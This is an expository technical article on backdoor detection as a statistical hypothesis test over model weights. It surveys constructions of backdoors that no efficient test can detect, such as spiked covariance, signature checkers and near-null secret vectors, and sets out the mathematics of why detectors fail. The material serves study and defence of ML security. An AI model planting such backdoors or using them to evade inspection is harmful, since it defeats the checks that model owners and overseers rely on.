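# Backdoor detection as a hypothesis test over model weights, and why the test is conjectured to be intractable

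## Backdoors, trained weights and hypothesis tests

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger, a change the attacker knows how to make. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. A neural network consists of an architecture, which specifies how to turn an input into an output, and weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can search them for signs of tampering. Researchers have restated that search as the statistical problem of deciding whether the weights came from the distribution that honest training produces or the one that an attacker's procedure produces. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no fast test can distinguish the two for two simple kinds of network, provided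 that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and complexity theorists suppose. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) conjectures something similar for modern trained networks.

### Who could plant a backdoor

In an early example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign bore a particular sticker. Its accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than 1%, so a customer who tested it on a private set of images would have noticed almost nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues considered two attackers: an outside service that a customer pays to train a network, and a publisher whose pre-trained model the customer downloads and adapts to a new task. The backdoor persisted after they retrained the network on Swedish signs, and the network did 25% worse on average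 when the trigger was present.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret backdoor key that it can use to change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves the loan. The bank can measure accuracy on past customers, but applications altered this way are so rare among ordinary ones that spot checks will almost never find one. Adversarial examples, which are small input changes that fool even an honestly trained network, differ from this kind of backdoor because anyone can find them without a secret key.

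Organisations now commonly take trained models from vendors, open repositories and general-purpose foundation models, often with little or no view of the training data. For this reason, the US intelligence community's research agency concentrated on inspecting models after training in its multi-year programme on detecting backdoors, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, backdoored an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in about an hour for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

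In *Backdoors in ML Models*, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) allow the attacker to change the training data, the training algorithm, the finished model and the randomness used in training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists the random number generator among the code an attacker might modify. The tester, meaning the party or algorithm that must decide whether someone tampered with the model, examines the model afterwards. In the most favourable case, the tester has white-box access and sees the architecture and every weight. In a less favourable case, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs.

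### Training as a random draw

Honest training has no single correct result, so the tester can't just compare a model's weights with the correct list of numbers. Training starts from random weights and improves them in many small steps, each using a small batch of examples from a shuffled dataset. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes a typical way to set the starting weights, which is to draw each one from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and a variance that depends on how many inputs the layer has. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) likewise describes the order of the data as one draw from all the possible orders. Many training recipes also distort the examples at random, and some add new noise at every step.

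Programmers can fix most of these choices by setting a seed, a number from which the computer generates its "random" values, but the final weights can still vary. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with identical starting weights, data order and training noise. The final weights still differed by about 5–6% of their norm (their overall length as a vector), with one run 33% away. The differences arose because several graphics processors add up numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding, and the tiny differences compound. The quality of the images hardly changed, so weights can differ considerably with little effect on performance. A seed does not control this effect. Some software can switch it off, though this reduces speed by around 15% for the library examined in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural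 Network Optimization*.

How much each source of randomness contributes depends on the setting. The experiments in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) varied one source at a time, and in one training regime any single source produced as much run-to-run spread in accuracy as all of them combined. Dufour and colleagues found smaller effects. Training noise alone reproduced 77% of the full spread in their quality score, starting weights 67%, and data order 51%. In both cases, an honest trainer who fixes one source still leaves plenty of randomness in the others.

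A "clean model" is a draw from the clean distribution, which is the distribution over weights that the tester assumes when nobody has tampered. The attacker's procedure produces the tampered distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues use this view in their strongest constructions, where the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in the random draws.

### Errors, advantage and total variation distance

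The tester's null hypothesis is that the weights came from the clean distribution, and the alternative is that they came from the tampered one. A test is any rule that takes the weights and either flags the model or passes it. Flagging a clean model is a false positive, and passing a tampered one is a miss. Even a careful test can produce false positives, because a clean model may contain the "natural" trojans that Reese and colleagues describe. These are shortcuts that a network learns by itself, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger.

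A low miss rate doesn't show that a test works, because a test that flags every model also has a miss rate of zero. A more useful measure is the test's advantage, which is the absolute difference between the rate at which it flags tampered models and the rate at which it flags clean ones. Flagging every model has an advantage of zero, as does flagging models by coin toss. The difference is absolute because a tester can turn a reliably wrong test into a good one by reversing its verdicts.

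Write $P_0$ for the clean distribution, $P_1$ for the tampered one, and $R$ for the set of weight settings that a test flags. The total variation distance is the largest advantage that any test can reach, however slow that test may be:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\max_R\,|P_1(R)-P_0(R)|.$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. It also puts a ceiling on success. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether the tester receives a clean model or a tampered one, which is what "equal priors" means. The tester is right when a tampered model lands inside $R$ or a clean one lands outside it, so the success rate is

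$$\tfrac12 P_1(R)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-P_0(R)\bigr)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl(P_1(R)-P_0(R)\bigr).$$

The best choice of $R$ contains exactly the weights that are more probable under tampering than under honest training. The bracket on the right then equals the total variation distance, and the best possible success rate is one half plus half that distance. If the distance is 0.1, no test can be right more than 55% of the time, however much computation it uses.

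### An example with one known direction

Suppose the tester can extract 100 independent values from a model. The values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance of 1 in a clean model or 1.5 in a tampered one. The natural test computes the sample variance by averaging the squared values, and flags the model if the result exceeds 1.2.

For clean models, the sample variance centres on 1 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/100}\approx0.14$. For tampered models, it centres on 1.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.21. The threshold is about 1.4 standard deviations from each centre, so the error rates are similar, with about 8% false positives and 7% misses. The advantage is about 0.85 and the success rate about 92%. The ideal threshold is slightly higher, near 1.22, but its advantage, which equals the total variation distance, is also 0.85 to two decimals.

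Almost all of that power comes from having many values. With a single value, the total variation distance between the two cases is only about 0.1, so the best possible test would be right 55% of the time.

The example is generous to the tester in three ways:

- It assumes that the tester knows where to look, that is, which 100 values to extract.
- It assumes a known clean variance. If honest training actually gave a variance of 1.2, the same threshold would flag nearly half of all clean models.
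- It assumes independence. If the 100 values carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the false positive rate would rise to about 22%.

Equal priors also make the test look more reliable than it would be if tampering were rare. If one model in a thousand is tampered with, the test raises about 90 false alarms for every tampered model it catches.

In a network the values could arise as follows. Each neuron in a layer has a list of incoming weights, which is a vector with as many coordinates as the layer has inputs, and a layer of 100 neurons supplies 100 such vectors. Their covariance matrix records how much they vary along every direction. Take a clean layer whose vectors have variance 1 in all directions, so that the covariance is the identity matrix $I$. A simple model of tampering adds variance along one hidden direction, a unit vector $v$:

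$$\Sigma=I+\theta\,vv^{\top}.$$

This extra variance is called a spike, and $\theta$ is its strength relative to the variance in the other directions. The variance along any unit direction $u$ is $1+\theta(u\cdot v)^2$, which equals $1+\theta$ along $v$ and 1 in directions perpendicular to $v$. With $\theta=0.5$, projecting the 100 vectors onto $v$ gives the 100 values in the example.

A tester who does not know $v$ has a much harder task. At 60 degrees from $v$ the variance is down to 1.125, and along a random direction in 1,000 dimensions it averages 1.0005, which is too close to 1 to distinguish with 100 samples. When $v$ has only a few non-zero coordinates, statisticians call the problem sparse PCA detection. Detection is harder still in real layers, because training also leaves correlations in the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* states its two hypotheses as a covariance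 with and without a spike in one layer, and warns that these correlations may look like a spike and cause false positives.

### Time limits and reductions

Total variation distance ignores how much computation a test needs. Suppose a tester knows that the hidden direction has 10 non-zero coordinates out of 1,000 and tries every possible set of ten. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets, so a machine that checked a billion per second would need about eight million years. This test counts in full towards the total variation distance, even though nobody could run it. Something similar may happen with real constructions. The experiments in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) include backdoors so strong that the clean and tampered distributions must differ measurably. In its closing remarks, the paper describes it as plausible, though unproven, that only inefficient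 tests can exploit the difference.

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^3$. Doubling $n$ multiplies $n^3$ by eight but squares $2^n$. This standard is crude because it includes impractical algorithms, such as one that takes $n^{50}$ steps, but it doesn't depend on anyone's hardware.

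Statements of this kind are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit. Goldwasser and colleagues call an advantage negligible if it eventually falls below every inverse power of $n$, such as $1/n$ or $1/n^2$. Their formal definition of an undetectable backdoor requires every polynomial-time test to have a negligible advantage. But a downloaded network has a fixed size, and an asymptotic theorem does not by itself specify how long it would take to test that network.

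Nobody knows how to prove outright that problems like these have no fast algorithm, so theorists use reductions. A reduction turns a solver for one problem into a solver for another. For example, finding the median of a list reduces to sorting, because you can sort the list and read off the middle entry. If finding the median were hard, sorting would have to be hard too. Goldwasser and colleagues apply this reasoning to one of their backdoors. Anyone with a fast test for it could use that test to tell ordinary Gaussian samples from samples with a hidden periodic pattern, and from there to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers have good reason to think are hard. The reduction works in only one direction, so a fast algorithm for the lattice problems would remove the guarantee that the backdoor is hard to detect, but would not by itself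 provide a way to detect it.

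## Undetectability as a statement about two distributions

Goldwasser and colleagues defined undetectability against all fast tests, including those not yet invented, because they wanted a guarantee that no later detector could overturn. People often use the word more loosely, calling a backdoor undetectable when it has evaded the detectors they tried. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which each new defence exploits traces that current attacks leave, and attackers then learn to suppress those traces.

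Their definition involves three algorithms. *Train* is the honest training algorithm, which takes data and a size parameter $n$ and returns a model. *Backdoor* is the attacker's replacement for it and returns a model together with a secret key. *Activate* uses the key to turn an input into a nearby one on which the tampered model gives the opposite answer. Train and Backdoor both make random choices, so for each $n$ they give a clean distribution $P_{0,n}$ and a tampered distribution $P_{1,n}$. The definition needs a whole family of each, because "polynomial time" has no meaning for a single fixed size. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, whatever the data distribution, every polynomial-time test $A$ satisfies

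$$\Bigl|\Pr_{h\sim P_{1,n}}[A(h)=1]-\Pr_{h\sim P_{0,n}}[A(h)=1]\Bigr|\le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Here $A(h)=1$ means the test flags the model $h$. The left side is the test's advantage, and the right side is shorthand for a negligible quantity.

The definition restricts the models the attacker produces, but not how the attacker makes them. Measuring accuracy on fresh data is a fast test, so if Train produces accurate models, Backdoor must too, and triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

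### Three levels of access

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability for three levels of access to the model. With statistical access, the tester sees only averages over the data, such as the model's average error, and the backdoor is undetectable if no average in an agreed set differs between the clean and backdoored models by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. A bank that receives only an accuracy figure has this kind of access. With black-box access, the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and with white-box access, it also sees the weights. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, because anyone who has the weights can run the model.

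One of their constructions works for any classifier and achieves black-box but not white-box undetectability. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier and overrides its output when part of the input is a valid signature. A tester who can only submit queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference, but a tester with the weights can find the checker inside the network.

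Goldwasser and colleagues also built a checker from lattice-based signatures that fits into four layers and looks more like part of an ordinary network, but they couldn't prove it would pass a white-box test. Their white-box guarantees apply to simpler networks with random first-layer weights.

### What the tester knows

The tester knows both Train and Backdoor. The definition fixes these two algorithms first and then considers every fast test, including tests designed to catch this specific attack, so a backdoor that escapes detection only because its method is secret doesn't count as undetectable. In the white-box constructions, the tester may also have the training data. It lacks only the attacker's key and the random choices behind it. Choudhary and colleagues similarly assume that the tester knows the attack in general and the data distribution, but not the attacker's random choices,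 the trigger or the class that the trigger produces.

A tester who knows both algorithms can run them to generate thousands of clean and tampered models, each tampered one with a fresh key, and train a classifier to separate the two kinds. The definition covers this strategy too, if the total work stays polynomial. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* assumes a weaker tester, a customer who lacks the data, expertise or computing power to train a clean model for comparison.

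### One model can hold many samples

The tester receives one model, which is a single draw from one of the two distributions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* accordingly describes detection as a single-sample test. That sounds close to hopeless, since a single number says little about the distribution it came from, but a weight matrix contains many numbers. In one of the random-weight networks that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse, honest training draws each neuron's vector of incoming weights independently from the same Gaussian. The attacker first picks a secret direction $v$ and then also draws the vectors independently, with a spike along $v$. For a layer with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the two distributions are

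$$P_0=\mathcal N(0,I_d)^{\otimes m},\qquad P_1=\mathbb E_v\Bigl[\mathcal N(0,I_d+\theta vv^{\top})^{\otimes m}\Bigr].$$

The symbol $\otimes m$ stands for $m$ independent draws, so one delivered layer gives the tester $m$ samples. The average over $v$ appears because the tester doesn't know which direction the attacker picked. A wider layer helps the tester because all the neurons in a tampered layer share the same $v$, so some of the vectors carry some information about $v$ that the tester can use when examining the rest.

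*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* tampers with layers of 512 or 768 neurons. Because the vectors in trained networks are correlated, these layers may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent samples.

### Negligible and vanishing advantage

Cryptographers require every fast test's advantage to be negligible. Choudhary and colleagues use a weaker standard, calling an attack undetectable if every fast test's advantage tends to zero, however slowly, as the network grows (written $o(1)$). According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the spike-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues also meets only this weaker standard.

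A simple test illustrates the gap. Take a layer with 100 neurons, 1,000 inputs and a possible spike of strength $\theta=0.5$ in an unknown direction. The tester ignores direction and adds up the squares of all 100,000 weights. The total averages 100,000 for a clean layer and 100,050 for a tampered one, with a standard deviation of about 447 either way. The best threshold has an advantage of about 0.045. If the number of inputs $d$ grows while everything else stays the same, the advantage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. It tends to zero but stays above $1/d$ for large $d$, so it isn't negligible.

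The difference matters when the tester can examine many models. Suppose a supplier tampers with either all of its models or none of them, using a new key each time. If the tester adds the squares over 720 such layers, the two cases are separated by three standard deviations, and the tester is right about 93% of the time. This would be impossible if the advantage on each model were negligible. When the tester can run both algorithms, as here, examining $q$ models gives it at most $q$ times the best advantage a fast test can get from one model, which is still negligible when $q$ is polynomial.

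A bound of $o(1)$ can also be weak at realistic sizes. Choudhary and colleagues use the width of the layer, $n$, as their size parameter. An advantage of $1/\ln n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, but it is still 0.16 at a width of 512.

### Hard cases for the definition

The same weights can arise with or without tampering, so they may not reveal whether someone tampered with the model. In the spike example, both distributions give every possible matrix a positive probability density, so no matrix is conclusive proof either way. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* creates this overlap by design, drawing its tampered matrices from the clean Gaussian distribution conditioned on a hidden near-solution. An honest trainer could in principle draw the same matrix by chance. The definition allows for this by comparing how often a test flags each kind of model, rather than requiring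 the test to always be right.

Clean models can also respond to triggers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* tested its triggers on both tampered and clean models. In one image classification task, the tampered model classified triggered pictures of cars as trucks 95% of the time, and the clean model did so 91% of the time. In another task, with two types of blood cell, the rates were 89% and 0%. A test that flags any model that a small input change can fool would therefore flag many clean models.

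Goldwasser and colleagues report that, for inputs with $d$ coordinates, their backdoors need a change of only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$, compared with about $\sqrt d$ for natural adversarial examples. A tester can't easily exploit this difference, because it would have to find the smaller change without the key.

A tester who has the key can usually detect the backdoor easily by applying the trigger to a few inputs and checking whether the answers flip. In the random-weight constructions, the key can also leak. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding the key, or a multiple of it, to the input, so anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can subtract the two and trigger the backdoor on other inputs. The signature-based backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because seeing many valid signatures doesn't help anyone forge another.

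*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* makes a stronger conjecture, that no practical test works even when the tester knows the spike strength and has an estimate of the hidden direction $v$. The paper assumes this knowledge because the direction comes from the boundary between two classes. The difficulty of searching for $v$ therefore can't justify the conjecture. With $v$ known and a clean variance of exactly 1, the 100 projected values in the earlier example gave an advantage of 0.85. The conjecture can hold only if clean layers vary enough among themselves to hide the spike.

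Whether a backdoor is detectable depends on the honest algorithm, Train, which may be unusual. If Train uses no randomness and the tester has the data, the tester can rerun it and detect any change by comparing the weights. At the other extreme, Train might already plant the backdoor. The two distributions are then identical and the backdoor is perfectly undetectable, but only because the algorithm we are calling honest isn't honest.

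*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) covers a less artificial case. The honest developer trains a network in any way they like and then obfuscates it, rewriting it so that it computes the same function but nobody can understand how. A company might do this to protect its methods or training data. If a strong form of obfuscation and standard cryptographic tools exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a network that is undetectable even with white-box access. Clean models in this setting are obfuscated too, so obfuscation isn't evidence of a backdoor. The result is purely theoretical, as the paper acknowledges, and it gives little protection to an attacker whose customers expect ordinary, unobfuscated weights.

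An ordinary change in honest training can make a test flag a clean model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest score among a group of clean models. The test flagged every backdoor in the study, but its false positive rate was based only on models trained with a single recipe. Two more clean models, trained with a learning rate (the size of each training step) a quarter as large, scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold.

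### Detection, trigger recovery and safety

A tester might want to know whether a backdoor exists, what triggers it, or whether the model is safe to use. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* treats naming the trigger as harder than detecting the backdoor, and an auditor screening many models would start with detection. A tester who recovers a candidate trigger can normally detect the backdoor too, by trying the candidate on the model. The reliability of this check depends on its false positive rate, because some triggers also work on clean models.

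Detecting a backdoor doesn't reveal its trigger. With the signature-based backdoor, a customer who has the weights can spot the checking circuit, conclude that someone tampered with the model, and reject it. Yet Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if the signatures are secure, no fast algorithm without the key can find a single input on which the tampered model differs from the original, even given the weights.

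Proving a model safe takes more than showing that nobody tampered with it, since an untampered model can still have natural weaknesses. Undetectable backdoors also limit safety certificates. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a training algorithm whose models have no adversarial examples. If an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm, every input to a tampered model has an adversarial example, but no fast test can distinguish the tampered models from the robust ones. A fast certifier that never approved a vulnerable model would then have to reject nearly all the robust models too, because otherwise its approvals would distinguish them from the tampered ones.

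### From indistinguishable distributions to "no detector works"

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. Getting from a theorem about two distributions to a claim about detectors in use takes several premises:

1. Models that nobody tampered with are draws from the clean distribution in the theorem. (This is the premise that later work disputes.)
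2. The attacker's models are draws from the tampered distribution, and the tester has neither the key nor a triggered input that would reveal it.
3. The mathematical problem behind the proof is as hard as researchers believe, so every polynomial-time test has a small advantage.
4. The advantage is already small at the sizes of network that people use.
5. The detector runs in polynomial time and sees only what the theorem allows, such as the finished model and the training data.
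6. A detector works only if it flags tampered models noticeably more often than clean ones.

If all six hold, no detector works against this attacker.

For the random-weight networks, the clean distribution is known because the honest algorithm specifies Gaussian weights. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for a network trained in the ordinary way. Choudhary and colleagues get around this by constructing a clean distribution, adding noise to a trained network.

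*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that such weights don't occur naturally. A detector that flags any network containing the added noise would flag the constructed clean models and the tampered ones equally often, so its advantage in the theorem is zero. But if honest suppliers never add the noise, the same detector would catch every tampered model in circulation with no false alarms. Choudhary and colleagues would call this detector unsound, because the constructed clean models give the same answers as the original and a correct detector has to pass them.

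## Tests that fail even with unlimited computing power

A tester with unlimited time could run the best possible test, so its advantage would equal the total variation distance between the clean and tampered distributions. The attacker could no longer rely on cryptographic assumptions, but detection could still fail if the two distributions were almost identical, even if the tester knew both exactly. It could also fail if the tester did not know which distributions to compare.

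### A secret vector that the first layer nearly erases

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* concerns networks whose first layer multiplies the input, a list of $n$ integers, by a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. An honest trainer fills $A$ with independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then keeps it fixed while training the later layers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a first layer compresses data while roughly preserving distances, provided that the data points were chosen without looking at $A$.

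The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$, and draws $A$ so that every coordinate of $Az$ lies between $-\kappa\sqrt n$ and $\kappa\sqrt n$. With an ordinary Gaussian matrix, these coordinates would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$, so when the tolerance $\kappa$ is small, the layer maps $z$ unusually close to zero. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding $z$ to the input. Since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x+z$ as for $x$, and the network gives almost the same output for both.

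### Clean matrices contain such vectors too

A clean matrix can also nearly erase a vector of plus and minus ones, purely by chance. For one fixed vector, the product with a given row falls within the tolerance with probability of about $0.8\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is small. All $m$ rows have to do this at once, and there are $2^n$ vectors to try, so the expected number of solutions is

$$\mathbb E[N]\approx 2^n(0.8\kappa)^m.$$

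With $n=1000$ inputs and $m=100$ outputs, the expected number passes 1 near $\kappa=0.0012$. It depends on the hundredth power of $\kappa$, so it rises abruptly, from about $2\times10^{-9}$ at $\kappa=0.001$ to more than $10^{21}$ at $\kappa=0.002$.

A high expected count doesn't guarantee that planting is safe for the attacker. Suppose one clean matrix in a million had $10^{12}$ solutions and the others had none. The average would be a million, yet a tester could catch nearly every tampered matrix by checking whether it had any solution. The proof therefore has to show that the number of solutions varies little between matrices.

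The reason is that the attacker picks every $z$ with equal probability, so a matrix with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to come up. Write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the clean and tampered probability densities and $N(A)$ for the number of solutions that $A$ has. Then

$$p_1(A)=p_0(A)\,\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left|\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]}-1\right|,$$

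where both averages are over clean matrices. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, planting would change nothing.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* bounds the variation using the ratio $\mathbb E[N^2]/\mathbb E[N]^2$. The numerator is the average number of pairs of solutions. Most pairs of plus-or-minus-one vectors agree on about half their coordinates, and a Gaussian matrix maps such a pair to nearly independent outputs, so the average number of pairs is close to the square of the average number of solutions. The paper proves that the ratio tends to 1 if $m$ grows, $n$ grows faster than $m$, and $\kappa$ is a suitable constant times $2^{-n/m}$. In the example, $2^{-n/m}$ is about 0.001, but the theorem does not give the constant. With $\kappa=0.002$, the proof's inequalities bound the total variation distance by about 0.34.

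Physicists and probabilists had already studied this count in the symmetric binary perceptron, a simple model of how much a neural network can memorise. In that model, the matrix holds the data and the vector of signs holds the weights. Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019), in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, conjectured that random and planted matrices are contiguous, which means that if an event's probability tends to zero for one kind of matrix, it also tends to zero for the other. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, proved this for matrices of plus and minus ones when the ratio $m/n$ is fixed below the value at which the expected count stops growing with $n$. The rough count therefore gives the right threshold in this limit.

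Contiguity rules out a test whose error rates both tend to zero, but a test could still beat random guessing by a constant margin. For $m/n=0.1$ and a small $\kappa$, the limiting distribution that Abbe and colleagues derived for $N/\mathbb E[N]$ implies a total variation distance of about 0.02. The newer theorem on Gaussian matrices shows that the distance itself tends to zero, but it requires $m/n$ to tend to zero as well.

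### The best available test

The tester can still do slightly better than guessing by adding up the squares of all the entries, as in the spike example. Each row of a tampered matrix has almost no component along $z$, so its squared length is smaller by about 1 on average. For $n=1000$ and $m=100$ the total falls by about 100, twice the change from the spike in a layer of the same size, so the advantage doubles to about 0.09. Given the upper bound of 0.34, the best possible test at $\kappa=0.002$ therefore has an accuracy somewhere between 54% and 67%.

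In general, the advantage of this test is proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* proves that no test, however slow, improves on that by more than a logarithmic factor. Unlimited computing power therefore adds little to a sum that a laptop can compute almost instantly. At $\kappa=0.002$, a tester that tried all $2^{1000}$ vectors would find an enormous number of solutions in both clean and tampered matrices. In a tampered matrix, the attacker's $z$ would be one of these solutions, but the tester could not distinguish it from the others.

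As with the spike, this advantage is not negligible, so examining many layers from one supplier raises the tester's success rate. It reaches 93% with 180 layers instead of 720.

### What the attacker gains

The backdoor is undetectable without any cryptographic assumption, but its usefulness depends on one, because the attacker would gain nothing by knowing $z$ if anyone could find pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs. The paper therefore defines the strength of the backdoor as the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient adversary without $z$ can achieve, divided by the largest difference that the attacker ever gets by adding $z$.

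The main theorem applies to every efficient training algorithm for networks of this type. An attacker can modify the algorithm, changing only how it draws the first layer, so that the total variation distance is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$ up to logarithmic factors. The strength is at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}},$$

again up to such factors, where $\beta\ge1$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With $n=1000$, $m=100$ and no distortion ($\beta=1$), the formula gives only about 3. With $n=10{,}000$ it gives about $10^{27}$. Distortion can use up much of this, because an activation function in common use, the leaky ReLU, can multiply $\beta$ by 100 in every layer.

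The guarantee depends on how hard it is to find solutions that certainly exist. In *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) compare the tolerance at which solutions exist, around $2^{-n/m}$, with the tolerance that the best efficient algorithms reach, around $\sqrt{m/n}$. Ignoring constants, these are 0.001 and 0.3 in the example. They prove that any algorithm that did much better than $\sqrt{m/n}$ could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

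Their reduction starts from an arbitrary lattice, draws random points, and records each point's position within its lattice cell. These positions look uniformly random whatever the lattice is. A solver then finds signs that make the signed sum of the positions close to zero, and the reduction uses them to build a lattice vector shorter than those it started with. The proof needs $n$ to be larger than a fixed power of $m$, so it does not cover networks in which $n$ is only ten times $m$. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for a similar gap when the coordinates can be any integers up to a bound. The backdoor needs this extension because an adversary may compare any two integer inputs.

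A trainer could also use the backdoor to prove ownership of a model. Revealing $z$ would be convincing evidence that the trainer had planted the backdoor, since nobody could feasibly find such a vector in a clean matrix.

### Limits and experiments

The first layer has to be random, frozen and much narrower than the input. The later layers must not compress the data, which excludes an ordinary classifier that reduces hundreds of features to ten class scores. The inputs have to be integers in a bounded range. If they could be any real numbers, anyone could use linear algebra to find a nonzero vector that $A$ maps exactly to zero, and the secret would give its holder no advantage.

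The attacker also has less control than in the loan example of Goldwasser and colleagues, where the backdoor reverses a decision. Here the attacker can make the network treat two different inputs alike but cannot choose the output. Even that may be harmless, since the owner would want the output to stay the same if every pixel of a photograph changed by one grey level out of 256. The demonstration in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* therefore adds a scaled-up copy of $z$.

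That demonstration used small pictures of clothes and a network whose first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs. The network produced embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar pictures near one another. A simple classifier applied to the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for linear models, so the frozen layer did not prevent useful learning. In the example shown, the embedding of an ankle boot picture with the trigger added was much closer to the embedding of the original picture than that of another boot picture was.

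The paper does not estimate the total variation distance for this network. Since $m$ is about a third of $n$, adding up squares should give an advantage of about 0.16. The expected number of solutions rises above 1 only when $\kappa$ reaches about 0.15, where the layer shrinks $z$ by a factor of about 12. An attacker who wants a much closer match has to choose a smaller $\kappa$, for which the theorem gives no protection.

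A second experiment used three algorithms to search for other vectors whose outputs were as small as a planted vector's. The matrices had 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. The planted vector gave outputs of size around $10^{-10}$. The best of the three algorithms found vectors with outputs of size 0.03 to 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger.

These planted vectors are very unlikely to occur by chance, since with 30 rows and $\kappa=10^{-9}$ the expected number of solutions in a clean matrix is about $10^{-243}$. The total variation distance is then practically 1, and a tester that could try all $2^{100}$ vectors would almost never be wrong. The paper leaves open whether efficient tests would still fail at such small values of $\kappa$.

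Its experiments offer only weak evidence that they would. A standard test of whether numbers follow a Gaussian distribution detected nothing unusual in any row of a tampered matrix, but it was applied to one row at a time, whereas the backdoor is a relation between all the rows and one hidden vector. There is also a limit to how small $\kappa$ can be, because LLL, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, recovers $z$ when $\kappa$ is too small. In trials with up to 50 columns and $m=0.3n$, LLL failed as long as $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$.

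### When the tester does not know the attacker

The tester in the Gaussian example knows how both the honest trainer and the attacker draw the matrix. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) asks whether one detector could work against attackers the tester knows nothing about. In this setting, the attacker poisons the training data but does not change the training algorithm. An honest trainer draws $N$ examples from a clean data distribution $Q_0$. The attacker replaces each example, with probability $\gamma$, by a draw from another distribution $Q_b$.

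The tester sees the trained weights and some extra clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker poisoned the data. Pichler and colleagues assume equal priors and require the tester's error probability to be at most $\alpha$ for every allowed pair $(Q_0,Q_b)$. They allow only pairs whose total variation distance is at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is now a small number such as 0.001, so the distributions of individual clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap.

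This looks like an easy problem, but their no-free-lunch theorem shows that no universal detector exists when the number of possible training examples is infinite. For every detector there are a clean distribution and an attacker that reduce it to guessing. If a single example can take $K$ different values (the "alphabet size"), the number of training examples has to be at least roughly

$$N\gtrsim\sqrt{\beta K\ln\frac1{2\alpha}}$$

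when $K$ is large. The number of extra clean examples does not appear, so collecting more of them cannot help.

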